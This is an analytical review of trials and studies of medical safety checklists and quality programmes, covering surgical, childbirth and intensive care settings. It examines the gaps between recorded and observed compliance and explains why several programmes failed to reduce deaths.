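*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a stepped-wedge trial run in 2009 and 2010 at two Norwegian hospitals, with 1,100 and 300 beds. Five specialties took part: orthopaedics, heart and chest surgery, neurosurgery, general surgery and urology. After three months of surgery as usual, the specialties began using a 20-item Norwegian version of the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart, in random order.

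The headline result was a fall in complications from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. The 11.5% covers only operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist, which were 2,263 of the 3,083 carried out after the surgeons' specialty had adopted it. Teams used some of the checklist in 613 operations and none of it in 207. Across all 3,083, the complication rate was 12.4%, a drop of 7.5 points.

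The figure for all operations is the better guide to what a hospital gains by adopting the checklist. It is an intention-to-treat result, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of what staff then did. Excluding operations where staff skipped steps can make the checklist look more effective than it is, as it probably did at the Dutch hospital described earlier.

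The two rates also imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations with partial or no checklist use, which is higher than with full use but clearly lower than the original 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, or something other than the checklist may have been improving.

The trial adjusted for date to guard against a trend. Complications did become less common as the study went on, but when Haugen and colleagues put both the date and the checklist into one model, the date made no difference, while operations without the checklist had about twice the odds of a complication (interval 1.40 to 2.88). Adjusting for specialty, age, illness and urgency did not change the estimate much. This is reassuring, but five clusters starting a few weeks apart provide little information for separating the checklist's effect from a trend. All three specialties at the larger hospital also started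 before the two at the smaller one, so some comparisons between specialties that had started and those still waiting are in effect comparisons between hospitals. The adjusted figures again leave out the 820 operations.

Complications fell significantly in four specialties but not in general surgery. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance (P = 0.15). It fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller hospital and from 1.4% to 1.3% at the larger one. The smaller hospital's result rests on few deaths, and some difference between two hospitals is likely by chance.

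The Norwegian trial weakens the conclusion some drew from the Ontario results, that the checklist has nothing to offer hospitals in rich countries. But the trial was small, and all the specialties in it had agreed to take part.

### Coaching for safer births in India

A much larger trial, BetterBirth, tested WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist in 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. The checklist covers 28 practices at four points: admission, just before the mother starts pushing, soon after the birth, and discharge. The researchers matched the facilities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for the programme.

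The programme was mainly coaching. Nurses from outside the facility visited for a full day twice a week at first, then less often, and stopped after eight months. They watched births, gave feedback and helped staff deal with obstacles, for example by pressing a manager to obtain a missing drug. They did not teach clinical skills, and the only supplies they brought were paper copies of the checklist.

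The coaches made almost all the planned visits, averaging 42.1 out of 43. Independent nurses observed births in 15 of the pairs and found that, two months into the programme, staff in coached facilities carried out 72.8% of 18 essential practices, compared with 41.7% in uncoached facilities.

Coaching did not reduce harm. The researchers followed up 157,145 mothers and their babies for a week after birth, 99.7% of those enrolled. A death or serious complication occurred in 15.1% of cases in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others, a relative risk of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18).

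Most of those events were complications that mothers or relatives reported, usually by telephone, so reporting errors could have obscured a real difference. Deaths are less likely to be misreported, and they also showed no benefit, occurring in 4.9% of cases with the programme and 4.7% without it. The confidence interval for deaths runs from an 11% fall to a 20% rise. An 11% fall would mean that the programme prevented about five deaths per 1,000 births, so the trial doesn't prove that it was useless, but it does rule out the dramatic improvement its designers hoped for.

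Lack of headroom can't be the reason. Nearly 47 of every 1,000 babies in the comparison facilities were stillborn or died within a week.

### After the coaches left

The observers returned 12 months after the programme began, four months after the last coaching visit.

| Share of observed births | Coached facilities, 2 months | Coached facilities, 12 months | Comparison facilities, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
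| Checklist used at admission | 56.8% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Checklist used in the hour after birth | 74.3% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Mother's blood pressure taken at admission | 57.8% | 21.7% | 1.1% |
| Oxytocin given within a minute of birth, to prevent bleeding | 79.5% | 53.9% | 14.8% |
| Clean towel ready | 84.1% | 70.8% | 30.1% |
| Average share of the 18 practices carried out | 72.8% | 61.7% | 43.9% |

Use of the checklist at admission fell by more than two-thirds, but the practices themselves declined less. The gap between coached and comparison facilities narrowed from 31 points to 18, so more than half of the gain remained. Staff kept up towel preparation more reliably than blood pressure checks. Nobody collected data on why staff stopped using the checklist, but the trial's researchers suggest that facilities may have run out of copies or that staff may have felt they already knew the items.

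Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, used 2,083 observed births in the coached facilities to examine whether the amount of coaching mattered. Six coaching visits in the previous month were associated with 1.3 more essential practices per birth. The total number of visits since the start had no clear relationship with practice, which suggests that staff responded more to recent coaching than to everything they had learned so far. This is uncertain because visits became less frequent over time, so births with little recent coaching were also the late ones. Barnhart and colleagues recommend frequent coaching over a longer period. That might well preserve good practice, but they found no sign that facilities with more coaching had fewer deaths or complications.

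### Why deaths did not fall

Staff may have lacked the skills, drugs and support to act on the problems the checklist revealed. A blood pressure reading can reveal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but only treatment prevents the seizures that may follow. Two months into the programme, coached staff took blood pressure at some point in 68% of births, while staff in the comparison facilities did so in 7%. Yet coached staff gave magnesium sulphate, the standard drug for preventing those seizures, to only one woman in 1,259. The observers recorded whether staff took a measurement, but did not assess how well they took it or how they responded to the result.

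In *10 Lessons From The BetterBirth Study*, the trial's director, Katherine Semrau, also describes problems beyond the delivery room. Women often arrived late in labour. Half of those in the coached facilities gave birth within an hour and 45 minutes of admission, which left little time to treat a complication or transfer the mother. Many women went home well before the recommended 24 hours. Many of the 149 women who died had been transferred to larger hospitals, where they often had difficulty getting adequate care.

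Another possibility is that the programme improved the wrong practices. In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, Semrau, Miller and colleagues linked observed care during 3,274 births to what happened to each baby. Each additional step of direct care, such as taking a temperature or giving oxytocin, was associated with 27% lower odds of stillbirth or death within a week. Having more supplies at the bedside made no difference. A programme that mainly gets staff to prepare supplies would therefore do little good, although BetterBirth also produced large gains in direct care.

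The trial's results show that these associations can't be mostly cause and effect. Among babies born alive, Semrau and colleagues found 22% lower odds of death in the first week for each additional practice out of 18. Coached staff carried out 5.6 more practices per birth than comparison staff at two months, and 3.2 more at 12 months. If each practice cut the odds by 22%, the coached facilities should have had 75% lower odds of newborn death at the start (0.78 to the power 5.6 is 0.25) and 55% lower odds at the end. In fact, 3.1% of their newborns died in the first week, against 2.8% in the comparison facilities.

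Something else must explain most of the pattern. Well-run facilities probably follow more steps and also lose fewer babies for other reasons. A baby's condition also affects which steps staff follow. Babies whom staff weighed died at a third of the rate of those they did not weigh, because staff don't generally weigh a dying baby.

The remaining explanation is that adherence rose but not far enough. Even when coaching was most intensive, staff cleaned their hands properly before only 35% of births, and kept the baby against the mother's skin for a full hour in 19%. A facility could also receive all its coaching visits while much of its staff hardly saw a coach. Barnhart and colleagues found that 53 of the 60 facilities received all 43 visits, but the average birth attendant was coached only ten times, and 34% of attendants were coached fewer than five times. However, harm was no lower during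 the months of intensive coaching, when adherence was highest. If there is a level of adherence at which deaths begin to fall, it is probably above 73%.

A lack of skills and support seems the most likely main cause, because it would explain how measurement could improve so much without treatment following. The trial can't confirm this. Testing it would require also giving some coached facilities, chosen at random, clinical training, supplies and a working referral system.

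### Three childbirth trials combined

Researchers have also tested the childbirth checklist in smaller randomised trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, combined their results with those of BetterBirth. Adherence to 15 practices was 24 percentage points higher in the facilities assigned to the checklist, but deaths did not differ significantly. About 95% of the births in the analysis of deaths were in India, so that finding largely reflects BetterBirth.

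Kaplan and colleagues also calculated a complier estimate, which is how much practice improved where staff actually used the checklist. Staff used it in 60% of observed births in India, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia. Suppose that staff use the checklist in 60% of births, that practice improves by an average of 24 points across all births, and that it doesn't improve where nobody uses the checklist. The whole gain must then come from the 60%, so practice in those births must improve by an average of 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 points. The published estimate is also 40 points, with an interval of 35 to 45.

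This method is better than dropping the births without a checklist, as the Norwegian headline figure did with operations, because it starts from the difference that random assignment produced. But it assumes that the programme affected practice only through the checklist, and the BetterBirth follow-up suggests otherwise. At 12 months, practice in the coached facilities was still 18 points better, although staff used the checklist in only about 35% of births, even at the point where use was most common. The same division gives 18 ÷ 0.35, or about 51 points. Comparison facilities were carrying out 44% of the practices, so the largest possible gain was 56 points, and a 51-point gain would have required almost perfect care in births with a checklist. It is much more likely that staff had learned from their coaches and did better whether or not they used the checklist. The 40-point figure therefore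 probably includes some of the effect of coaching as well as that of the checklist.

The most hopeful finding is that, in the facilities and months where observers were recording care, there were 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births with the checklist than without it (interval 1.1 to 18.5). Less use of oxytocin before delivery is a plausible mechanism. Oxytocin is useful after the birth, but giving it carelessly to speed up labour can harm the baby. In BetterBirth, coached staff gave it before delivery in 32% of observed births, against 70% in the comparison facilities.

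The estimated effect is large enough to warrant caution. Facilities in the three trials started with about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births, so a fall of 9.8 would be a reduction of around 60%. The complier estimate is a fall of 14.5 per 1,000, which would mean that using the checklist prevents nearly all stillbirths. Across BetterBirth as a whole, the rate was 18.9 per 1,000 in the coached facilities and 20.1 in the others, and the largest reduction within the confidence interval was 24%.

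The observed facilities were also not a random sample. The Indian ones all came from one region, and the researchers in Indonesia and Pakistan chose facilities with enough births to observe. Both groups had observers, so the effect of observation alone should cancel out. But staff who have a checklist may use it much more when they know someone is watching. The checklist could therefore benefit mothers in the observed facilities but show no benefit when a health ministry distributes it without observers.

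Across all the facilities, the checklist was associated with 10.7 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births where the starting rate was low, but with no such reduction where it was high. Kaplan and colleagues think that places with poor care need more support than a checklist and coaching can give. That fits the missing-skills explanation for BetterBirth, since a facility may have many preventable deaths because its staff lack the skills to prevent them. The amount of preventable harm limits how much a programme can achieve, but a programme won't necessarily achieve more where there is more harm to prevent.

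The reported reduction of 10.7 stillbirths per 1,000 births is doubtful, because the average Pakistani facility started with fewer than five. A randomised trial in Kenya and Uganda, where the comparison group also had the checklist, provides better support for the same idea. Kaplan and colleagues credit that programme's success partly to skills training and practice on simulated emergencies.

### Daily checklists in Brazilian intensive care

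In *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists*, Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues randomly assigned 118 Brazilian intensive care units to continue as usual or to adopt a daily checklist, with goals for each patient and reminders to doctors about 11 aspects of care. Here too, some practices improved but deaths did not fall.

Among 6,761 patients, 32.9% of those in units with the programme died in hospital, compared with 34.8% of those in the other units. The difference disappeared after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.82 to 1.26). Six of 20 secondary outcomes improved, including gentler ventilator settings, lighter sedation and less use of central lines. One false positive would be normal among 20 tests, so six improvements suggest that care did change.

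Deaths in intensive care have many causes, and most of the 11 items could affect only a few of them. The line-infection programme's goal was easier to reach, since cleaning the skin and wearing sterile barriers act directly on how bacteria get in. That can't be the full explanation, because line infections did not fall significantly in Brazil either. The trial phase also lasted only about eight months, and a longer one might have shown more improvement.

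### Bristol's maternity training in Scotland

Training programmes have had the same difficulty. PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training) began in 2000 at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. Midwives, obstetricians, anaesthetists and others rehearse emergencies together on their own ward. A common measure of its success is the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of babies with a low score five minutes after birth fell from 0.86% to 0.44% in Bristol, and that brain injuries from lack of oxygen also halved.

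Those were before-and-after results from the hospital that invented the training. *THISTLE*, the protocol for a Scottish trial, argues for a randomised test in places other than "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres". Twelve large maternity units took part, in three groups of four due to start six months apart. Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course, and those four were then supposed to train all their colleagues.

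*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, by Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, analysed 87,204 births. The rate of low Apgar scores rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it, so Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes". But the raw comparison is misleading because births after the training in a stepped-wedge trial are, on average, later than those before it, so a rising trend can make any programme look harmful. After adjustment for the trend, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with the training, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.63 to 1.01) just included 1, or no effect.

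The units did not keep to their schedule. Two never introduced the training, some started early and others late. Late starters and non-starters should dilute a real benefit, so the apparent benefit should have grown when the analysis used the dates on which units actually began. It disappeared instead (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.84 to 1.22). This second analysis loses some of the protection against bias that the random order provided, because keen units may have chosen to start early. Still, the two results together give little reason to think that the training, as Scottish units delivered it, helped.

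The results are weaker evidence about the Bristol version, because what the units taught also varied widely. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use the authentic materials, include the teamwork training and repeat it every year. Such a condition can be used to explain away any failure, but Lenguerrand and colleagues did document large departures from the plan.

Collins (2021), in *Understanding the Implementation of Effective Intrapartum Training*, studied four Scottish units to find out why some established the training and others struggled. Staff found it hard to leave the wards to attend, and some were afraid of performing badly in front of colleagues. Units relied heavily on the trainers' goodwill. A committed local champion and support from managers helped. Smaller units started earlier, and their staff already had more positive attitudes to safety. With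 only four units, Collins could not tell whether size or attitudes made the training easier to establish.

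## Recorded and observed compliance with checklists

Hospitals usually judge whether staff carry out a checklist from forms the same staff fill in, as Ontario's hospitals did when they reported use of 98% or more. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, compared such forms with what happened in the operating rooms of one Australian hospital. An audit of patients' notes found 100% compliance, while observers in the rooms found 3.5%. Because the notes showed full compliance throughout, a manager could not have used them to tell a careful team from a careless one.

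### One set of operations, three compliance rates

A compliance rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) reviewed video and audio recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room at Copenhagen's university hospital. Every team held the first two of the checklist's three pauses, so a hospital that counts those pauses would report 100% compliance. But on average, the teams said 47% of the 28 items aloud at the right time. No team exceeded 72%, so an all-or-nothing score, like the one the Institute for Healthcare Improvement uses for care bundles, would be zero.

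In the electronic records of the same operations, 89% of the items had a tick.

| Item | Operations where someone said it at the right time (of 45) | Operations where a nurse ticked it (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 45 | 39 |
| Known allergies | 37 | 40 |
| Risk of a difficult airway | 15 | 32 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood | 2 | 31 |
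| Introduction of the team | 3 | 43 |
| Anaesthetist's expected problems | 10 | 40 |
| Final count of instruments and sponges | 15 | 42 |

Part of the gap between recorded and observed compliance arises because the researchers counted a check only if staff spoke about it at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter without announcing it. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they closed the wound. The video is therefore better evidence of what staff said than of what they checked. This limitation doesn't apply to team introductions, which have to be spoken.

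The pattern of ticks suggests that nurses entered many of them all at once. In 31 operations, the record of the first pause was nearly complete and always included blood loss, antibiotics and the display of scans. In the other 14, all three items were blank. On the video, teams mentioned blood loss in only two of the 45 operations, antibiotics in five and the display of scans in one.

Computer forms may encourage staff to record checks they haven't done. Saturno, Soria-Aledo and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding WHO surgical checklist implementation*, studied a network of nine Spanish hospitals and found that staff with an electronic form recorded more items but carried out fewer. This may be because clicking down a list takes little effort, but operations with electronic forms may also have differed in other ways. In a sample of 280 operations, the checklist was in the file in 83% and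 complete in 28%. The researchers also watched another 85 operations and found that even these records overstated what teams did.

Saturno and colleagues measured the agreement between records and observation with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below 0.13 for every item. Totals can hide this problem, as they do in the Copenhagen figures. Nurses ticked the risk of inhaling stomach contents in 31 operations and teams mentioned it in 30, but the record and the video agreed in only 26 of the 45 operations. Ticks placed at random would have agreed with the video in about 25, so kappa was about 0.03. A hospital with records like these would know how often its teams discussed the risk but not for which patients.

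### Small samples and the effect of being watched

The Copenhagen sample came from one operating room during the daytime, and all but one of the operations were planned. Three introductions in 45 operations are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 18%. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) covered 7,243 filmed operations at seven North American academic centres. Teams there introduced themselves in 42.6% of operations, far more often than in Copenhagen.

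Teams in the larger sample also held the pause but left out most of its content. The North American teams paused before the first cut in 98.4% of operations. They covered 31% of the pause's prompts when they had introduced themselves and 19% when they had not, which works out at about 24% overall. They held the final debriefing in 62.3% of operations, and on average only 55% of the staff present stopped to take part.

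These figures probably overstate normal compliance because of the Hawthorne effect, so the true gap between records and practice may be even wider. In Copenhagen, the cameras had been in use for nearly a year, long enough for staff to get used to them. But the recorder ran only if staff and patients consented.

Outside attention can change behaviour considerably. Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024) describes a randomised trial by Overdyk and colleagues in which some teams got immediate feedback from people watching them on video. Their odds of carrying out the pause before the first cut were 3.4 times those of teams without feedback. Feedback influences behaviour more than silent observation does, so the trial gives only a rough idea of the effect of observation alone.

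### Form and purpose in two Auckland hospitals

Auckland City Hospital was one of the eight hospitals in the original checklist pilot. *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011) reports on 100 operations that a medical student observed there two years after the pilot. Teams nearly always held the checklist's first two pauses but almost never held the third.

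Usually a nurse read out the list, often to colleagues who were doing something else. The reader stated the patient's allergies in 95% of first pauses, but the anaesthetic team acknowledged this in only 23% of those cases. Surgeons were seldom in the room then, and never acknowledged it when they were. Everyone stopped and paid attention in only 15% of the pauses before the first cut. The anaesthetic team often answered questions about the airway and the machine abruptly or not at all, and Vogts and colleagues thought this discouraged nurses from asking them.

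*A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance* (Hannam, Glass and colleagues, 2013) then compared this hospital with a similar neighbour that had adopted the checklist independently and merged it with its existing routines. The researchers observed 100 operations at each hospital. The table also includes the earlier audit and a later one that followed a change in who led the checklist.

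| Share of operations with each pause | Pilot hospital, 2010 | Pilot hospital, 2013 study | Neighbour, 2013 study | Pilot hospital, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 99% | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| Before the first cut | 94% | 99% | 48% | 99% |
| Before the patient leaves | 2% | 22% | 9% | 84% |

The neighbouring hospital held each pause much less often than the pilot hospital. But when its teams held one of the first two pauses, at least two of the three professional groups (surgeons, anaesthetic staff and nurses) were more likely to be paying attention. The three groups at the neighbouring hospital shared the job of leading the checklist, while nurses always led it at the pilot hospital.

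Teams at the pilot hospital more often carried out the checklist's prescribed steps, while teams at the neighbouring hospital more often did what the steps were meant to achieve, which was to stop and listen to each other. It is hard to say which hospital's patients were better protected. Teams can't catch an error during a pause they skip, but they may also miss one if nobody listens while a nurse reads the checklist.

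A rough calculation suggests that the two hospitals may have been close in how often the whole team was engaged in the pause before the first cut. At the pilot hospital, this happened in about 15% of pauses, or about 15 in every 100 operations. The neighbour held 48 pauses per 100 operations, so it would have matched the pilot hospital if the whole team was engaged in just under a third of them. This comparison may make the neighbour look better than it was, because observers can rate attention only when a team holds a pause, and the teams that held one may have been the most committed.

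Hannam and colleagues concluded that hospitals outside a study should be cautious about expecting the benefits that participating hospitals report. That is sensible, but with only one hospital of each kind, something other than the pilot's research protocol could have caused the difference.

The pilot hospital later also divided leadership of the checklist, with anaesthetic staff leading the first pause, surgeons the second and nurses the third, all using a wall-mounted checklist. Ong, Devcich and colleagues, in *A 'paperless' wall-mounted surgical safety checklist with migrated leadership can improve compliance*, observed 111 operations two months after the change. Whole-team engagement before the first cut had risen from 15% to 92%. The third pause had become common, but the whole team was engaged in only 25% of those pauses. The results can't separate the effect of shared leadership from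 that of the wall chart, and two months is too short to tell whether the improvement lasted. Still, The Beryl Institute describes a study with 2,032 survey responses in which surgical staff in five countries also said shared leadership helped.

### Whether careful use protects patients

*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) examined how using the checklist well might improve patients' outcomes at one of the two hospitals in the Norwegian trial. It compared 1,398 operations without the checklist and 2,304 with it, and defined high-quality use as carrying out all three parts. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%.

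Both changes could reduce infections, but they are too small to explain the whole fall. If early antibiotics prevented every infection, only patients without them would be at risk. That group shrank from 45.5% to 36.9% of patients, which would reduce infections by 19%. The same generous assumption about warming blankets gives a reduction of 11%. Together, the two changes could account for a fall of about 28%, but infections fell by 51%. The rest must have come from something else the checklist changed, such as communication, or from other differences between the two sets of operations.

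Such differences are a problem because careful teams are more likely to use the checklist well, and their patients might do better even without it, as with the well-run facilities in BetterBirth. Singer, Molina and colleagues studied 207 operations at ten South Carolina hospitals, according to the trade magazine OR Manager. PSNet reports that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases, and that teams with better leadership, better communication and more supportive surgeons completed more of it. Teams that worked well together completed more of the conversation prompts, but not more of the procedural checks.

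Differences in patient risk also distort the link between compliance and outcomes. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, which can make compliance look more beneficial than it is. Singer and colleagues found that teams completed more items for older patients and in longer operations. These patients are generally at higher risk, so this pattern can make compliance look less beneficial.

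Filming more operations does not remove these biases. Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, used AI to score filmed checklists for 4,581 patients at a hospital in Dallas. Patients whose teams scored better were less likely to die, and those whose teams held better debriefings at the end were less likely to be admitted to intensive care. But when a patient collapses during surgery, the team may rush them to intensive care without a debriefing, in which case the emergency causes the poor score.

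Few studies have measured, in the same operations, both how many checklist items teams complete and how many they complete purposefully. OR Manager reports the results of one that did, covering 591 cases. Teams completed nearly the same share of items in operations with a delay (96.3%) as in those without one (95.6%), but the share they completed purposefully was slightly lower in the delayed operations (77.1% against 80.5%). Most of the delays involved missing or faulty equipment, which a purposeful check might have revealed in time. However, the difference is small, and a delay is much less serious than an infection or a death.

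Most studies of the checklist can't help settle the question because they don't describe how teams used it. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% gave any description of use. In those studies, the checklist was more clearly linked to communication and safety culture than to complications or deaths.

### Relaunching an underused checklist

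A better test is to improve how teams use the checklist and see whether patients benefit. In Adelaide, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign and coached staff, making changes as staff gave feedback. Observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63% over five audits. Staff felt that the new process made patients safer, but Brown and colleagues did not establish whether it reduced harm.

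Etheridge and colleagues studied a relaunch of the checklist at two large academic hospitals in Singapore. Patient Safety Solutions reports that teams there were already using the checklist in most operations, so a count of completed checklists had little room to improve. The researchers redesigned the list and how the hospitals introduced it, and trained observers rated teamwork in 161 operations before the relaunch and 91 at the end. According to Physician's Weekly, the average teamwork score rose from 37.1 to 42.4, and every measure of fidelity improved. Interruptions caused by devices fell by 86.5%, though the confidence interval runs from 22% to 98%.

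Deaths and serious complications also fell, but only in an exploratory analysis without a control group. The device result needs particular caution. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Device Briefing Tool and Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation* describes what appears to be the same project, in which teams also learned to use a briefing tool for a new surgical device, with help from Johnson & Johnson staff. That tool alone could have reduced device problems.

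Singapore General Hospital claims on HealthXchange that adverse events fell to zero after it tackled box-ticking. But a series of adverse events had prompted its review, so regression to the mean would probably have produced some of the improvement anyway.

### Differences between sites

How well surgical teams use the checklist seems to depend more on their hospital than on their type of surgery. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations observed at five UK hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of operations and the final pause in only 9%. They communicated all the required information in 55% of the pauses they attempted before the first cut, or 48% of all operations.

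Across the five hospitals, the share of operations in which teams attempted the pause before the first cut ranged from 42% to 100%. Active participation during those pauses ranged from 15% to 93%. Surgical specialty made no significant difference to how often teams attempted the pauses. The researchers concluded that hospitals needed to address their organisational culture, but five hospitals are too few to identify which parts of it matter.

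Sullivan, Miech and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining site-level fidelity within a national initiative*, looked for more specific causes at 18 US medical centres for military veterans. The intervention was a guidebook for reporting and investigating safety incidents, including those in care that the veterans' health system buys from outside providers. The researchers interviewed 45 staff and scored each centre from 0 to 2 on 13 elements of the guidebook. The centres' average scores ranged from 0.23 to 1.59, and the researchers classed the 12 centres that averaged 1 or more as higher fidelity.

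They then rated 12 possible influences, such as leadership, resources and culture. Good communication among staff and a shared belief that the guidebook was a priority best distinguished the higher-fidelity centres. Nine of the ten centres with the top rating for at least one of these had higher fidelity, compared with three of the other eight. Every centre with the top rating for leadership engagement also had the top rating for communication.

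The paper's abstract goes too far in calling good communication "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for higher fidelity, since four of the 12 higher-fidelity centres lacked the top rating for it. If the researchers had chosen their two influences in advance, a fit this good would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But they searched 12 influences and many combinations, which makes a chance fit much more likely.

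The ratings also overlap because the guidebook's elements include notifying the right people and sharing lessons across the organisation, so a centre with good communication already does part of what the guidebook requires. Both sets of ratings came from the same interviews, and the researchers did not observe whether staff did what they described.

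## Why the same programme took hold in some intensive care units and not others

During Matching Michigan, a team of social scientists did fieldwork in English intensive care units. They watched staff as well as talking to them, which can show whether staff do what they describe in interviews.

*A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene from one of these units. A trainee doctor was trying to put a line into a patient's neck when a consultant (a senior specialist) came over without a gown. A nurse offered him one. He refused, so she left it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind, but he never put it on. Most lines don't cause an infection, so this incident probably didn't affect the unit's infection count, but an observer could see that the nurse knew the rule and lacked the authority to insist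 on it.

Fieldwork is slow, which limits how many sites a team can cover. The English researchers' 910 hours averaged about 48 hours per unit, or roughly one long working week.

### Six explanations for Michigan's success

Nobody did fieldwork in Michigan while its programme was running, so Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) tried to explain afterwards how it had worked, in *Explaining Michigan*. Three social scientists studied the original plan and interviewed two of the programme's leaders, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost. Together, the five proposed six mechanisms by which the programme changed what staff did.

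One reason the programme took hold was pressure to join. Forty units signed up after the state hospital association advertised it in its newsletter. As word spread, others asked to take part, until the programme covered most of the state's intensive care beds. By then, staying out could have damaged a hospital's reputation. Sociologists call this process isomorphism, in which organisations in the same field grow alike, partly by copying the ones that seem successful.

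Frequent contact turned the units that joined into a community whose members cared what the others thought of them. Hundreds of people took part in weekly coaching calls at the start, and as many as 500 attended residential workshops held every six months. The organisers added a cocktail hour and handed out T-shirts listing every participating hospital. Teams from the units gradually took over most of the agenda and advised each other on problems such as colleagues who refused to follow the practices.

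The organisers also persuaded staff that the infections were preventable. Many intensive care clinicians had thought them unavoidable in very sick patients. At the workshops, the organisers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how widely infection rates varied between units, which suggested that the worst units could do better.

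The programme's tools had social effects as well as practical ones. A well-stocked cart saved doctors from hunting for supplies and showed staff that the hospital would spend money on the problem. The checklist reminded doctors of five practices and gave a nurse the job of watching a doctor and stopping the procedure if necessary. Some doctors complained that this might make them look stupid in front of colleagues, and some nurses feared that doctors would snap at them. The organisers encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, so that junior doctors would accept it too.

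Infection figures put further pressure on units. Each hospital could compare its own rate with anonymous figures for the whole group, and some teams revealed their identities to each other to discuss the differences. Many units kept a public count of the weeks since their last infection.

Finally, the organisers backed up their persuasion with what the study calls "hard edges". If a unit did not send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. They also told nurses to call them if a doctor would not stop an unsafe insertion. No nurse called for that reason, but some found that threatening to call was enough.

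### How much weight the explanation can bear

Much of this was not in the written plan. The cocktail hours, the T-shirts and the calls to chief executives came later, and the leaders dropped an improvement method that the plan had included. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Mary Dixon-Woods, DPhil* (2017), Dixon-Woods says that the leaders had tried and failed several times at Johns Hopkins before they took the programme to Michigan. A hospital that worked only from the published documents would have missed much of what the organisers had learned.

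The explanation in *Explaining Michigan* has the usual weaknesses of hindsight. Two of its five authors, Goeschel and Pronovost, had an obvious reason to credit the way they had run the programme. The analysis also covers only the average result. It does not compare units where infections fell sharply with units where they hardly fell, so it could not have shown whether the workshops, for example, made any difference. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that they did not test their account against data and describe it as a set of well-informed hypotheses.

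*Recipes for checklists and bundles* (Chopra and Shojania, 2012) offers a simpler explanation. It cites evidence that chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes can reduce infections by about as much as the whole programme did. If so, better teamwork may have been only a by-product. Managers may need persuading to buy chlorhexidine, but once it is the only antiseptic available, doctors will use it whether or not they get on with the nurses.

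This could explain a good part of Michigan's result, since many of its hospitals began stocking chlorhexidine within weeks of the programme's start. It is less convincing for practices that depend on someone's decision each time, such as putting on a gown or removing a line the patient no longer needs. Chopra and Shojania agree that these practices require nurses to speak up and doctors to listen.

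### The two programmes compared

The English organisers reproduced most of the Michigan programme's components, but they organised it very differently.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Joining | All units in one group | Four groups, one after another |
| First weeks | Six weeks of weekly coaching calls | Training in data collection |
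| Meetings | Workshops every six months, lasting 1.5 to 2 days with an overnight stay | Two training events for each group, lasting half a day or a day |
| Contact between meetings | Regular calls with 100 to 200 people | Calls that stopped because few people joined, and poorly attended webinars |
| Order of work | Teamwork and daily goals first, then measures against line infections and pneumonia | Three to six months of data collection, then everything in any order, with nothing on pneumonia |
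| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Whoever the unit chose |
| Were the practices new? | The checklist was new to the units | Government policy since 2007, apart from hats and masks |

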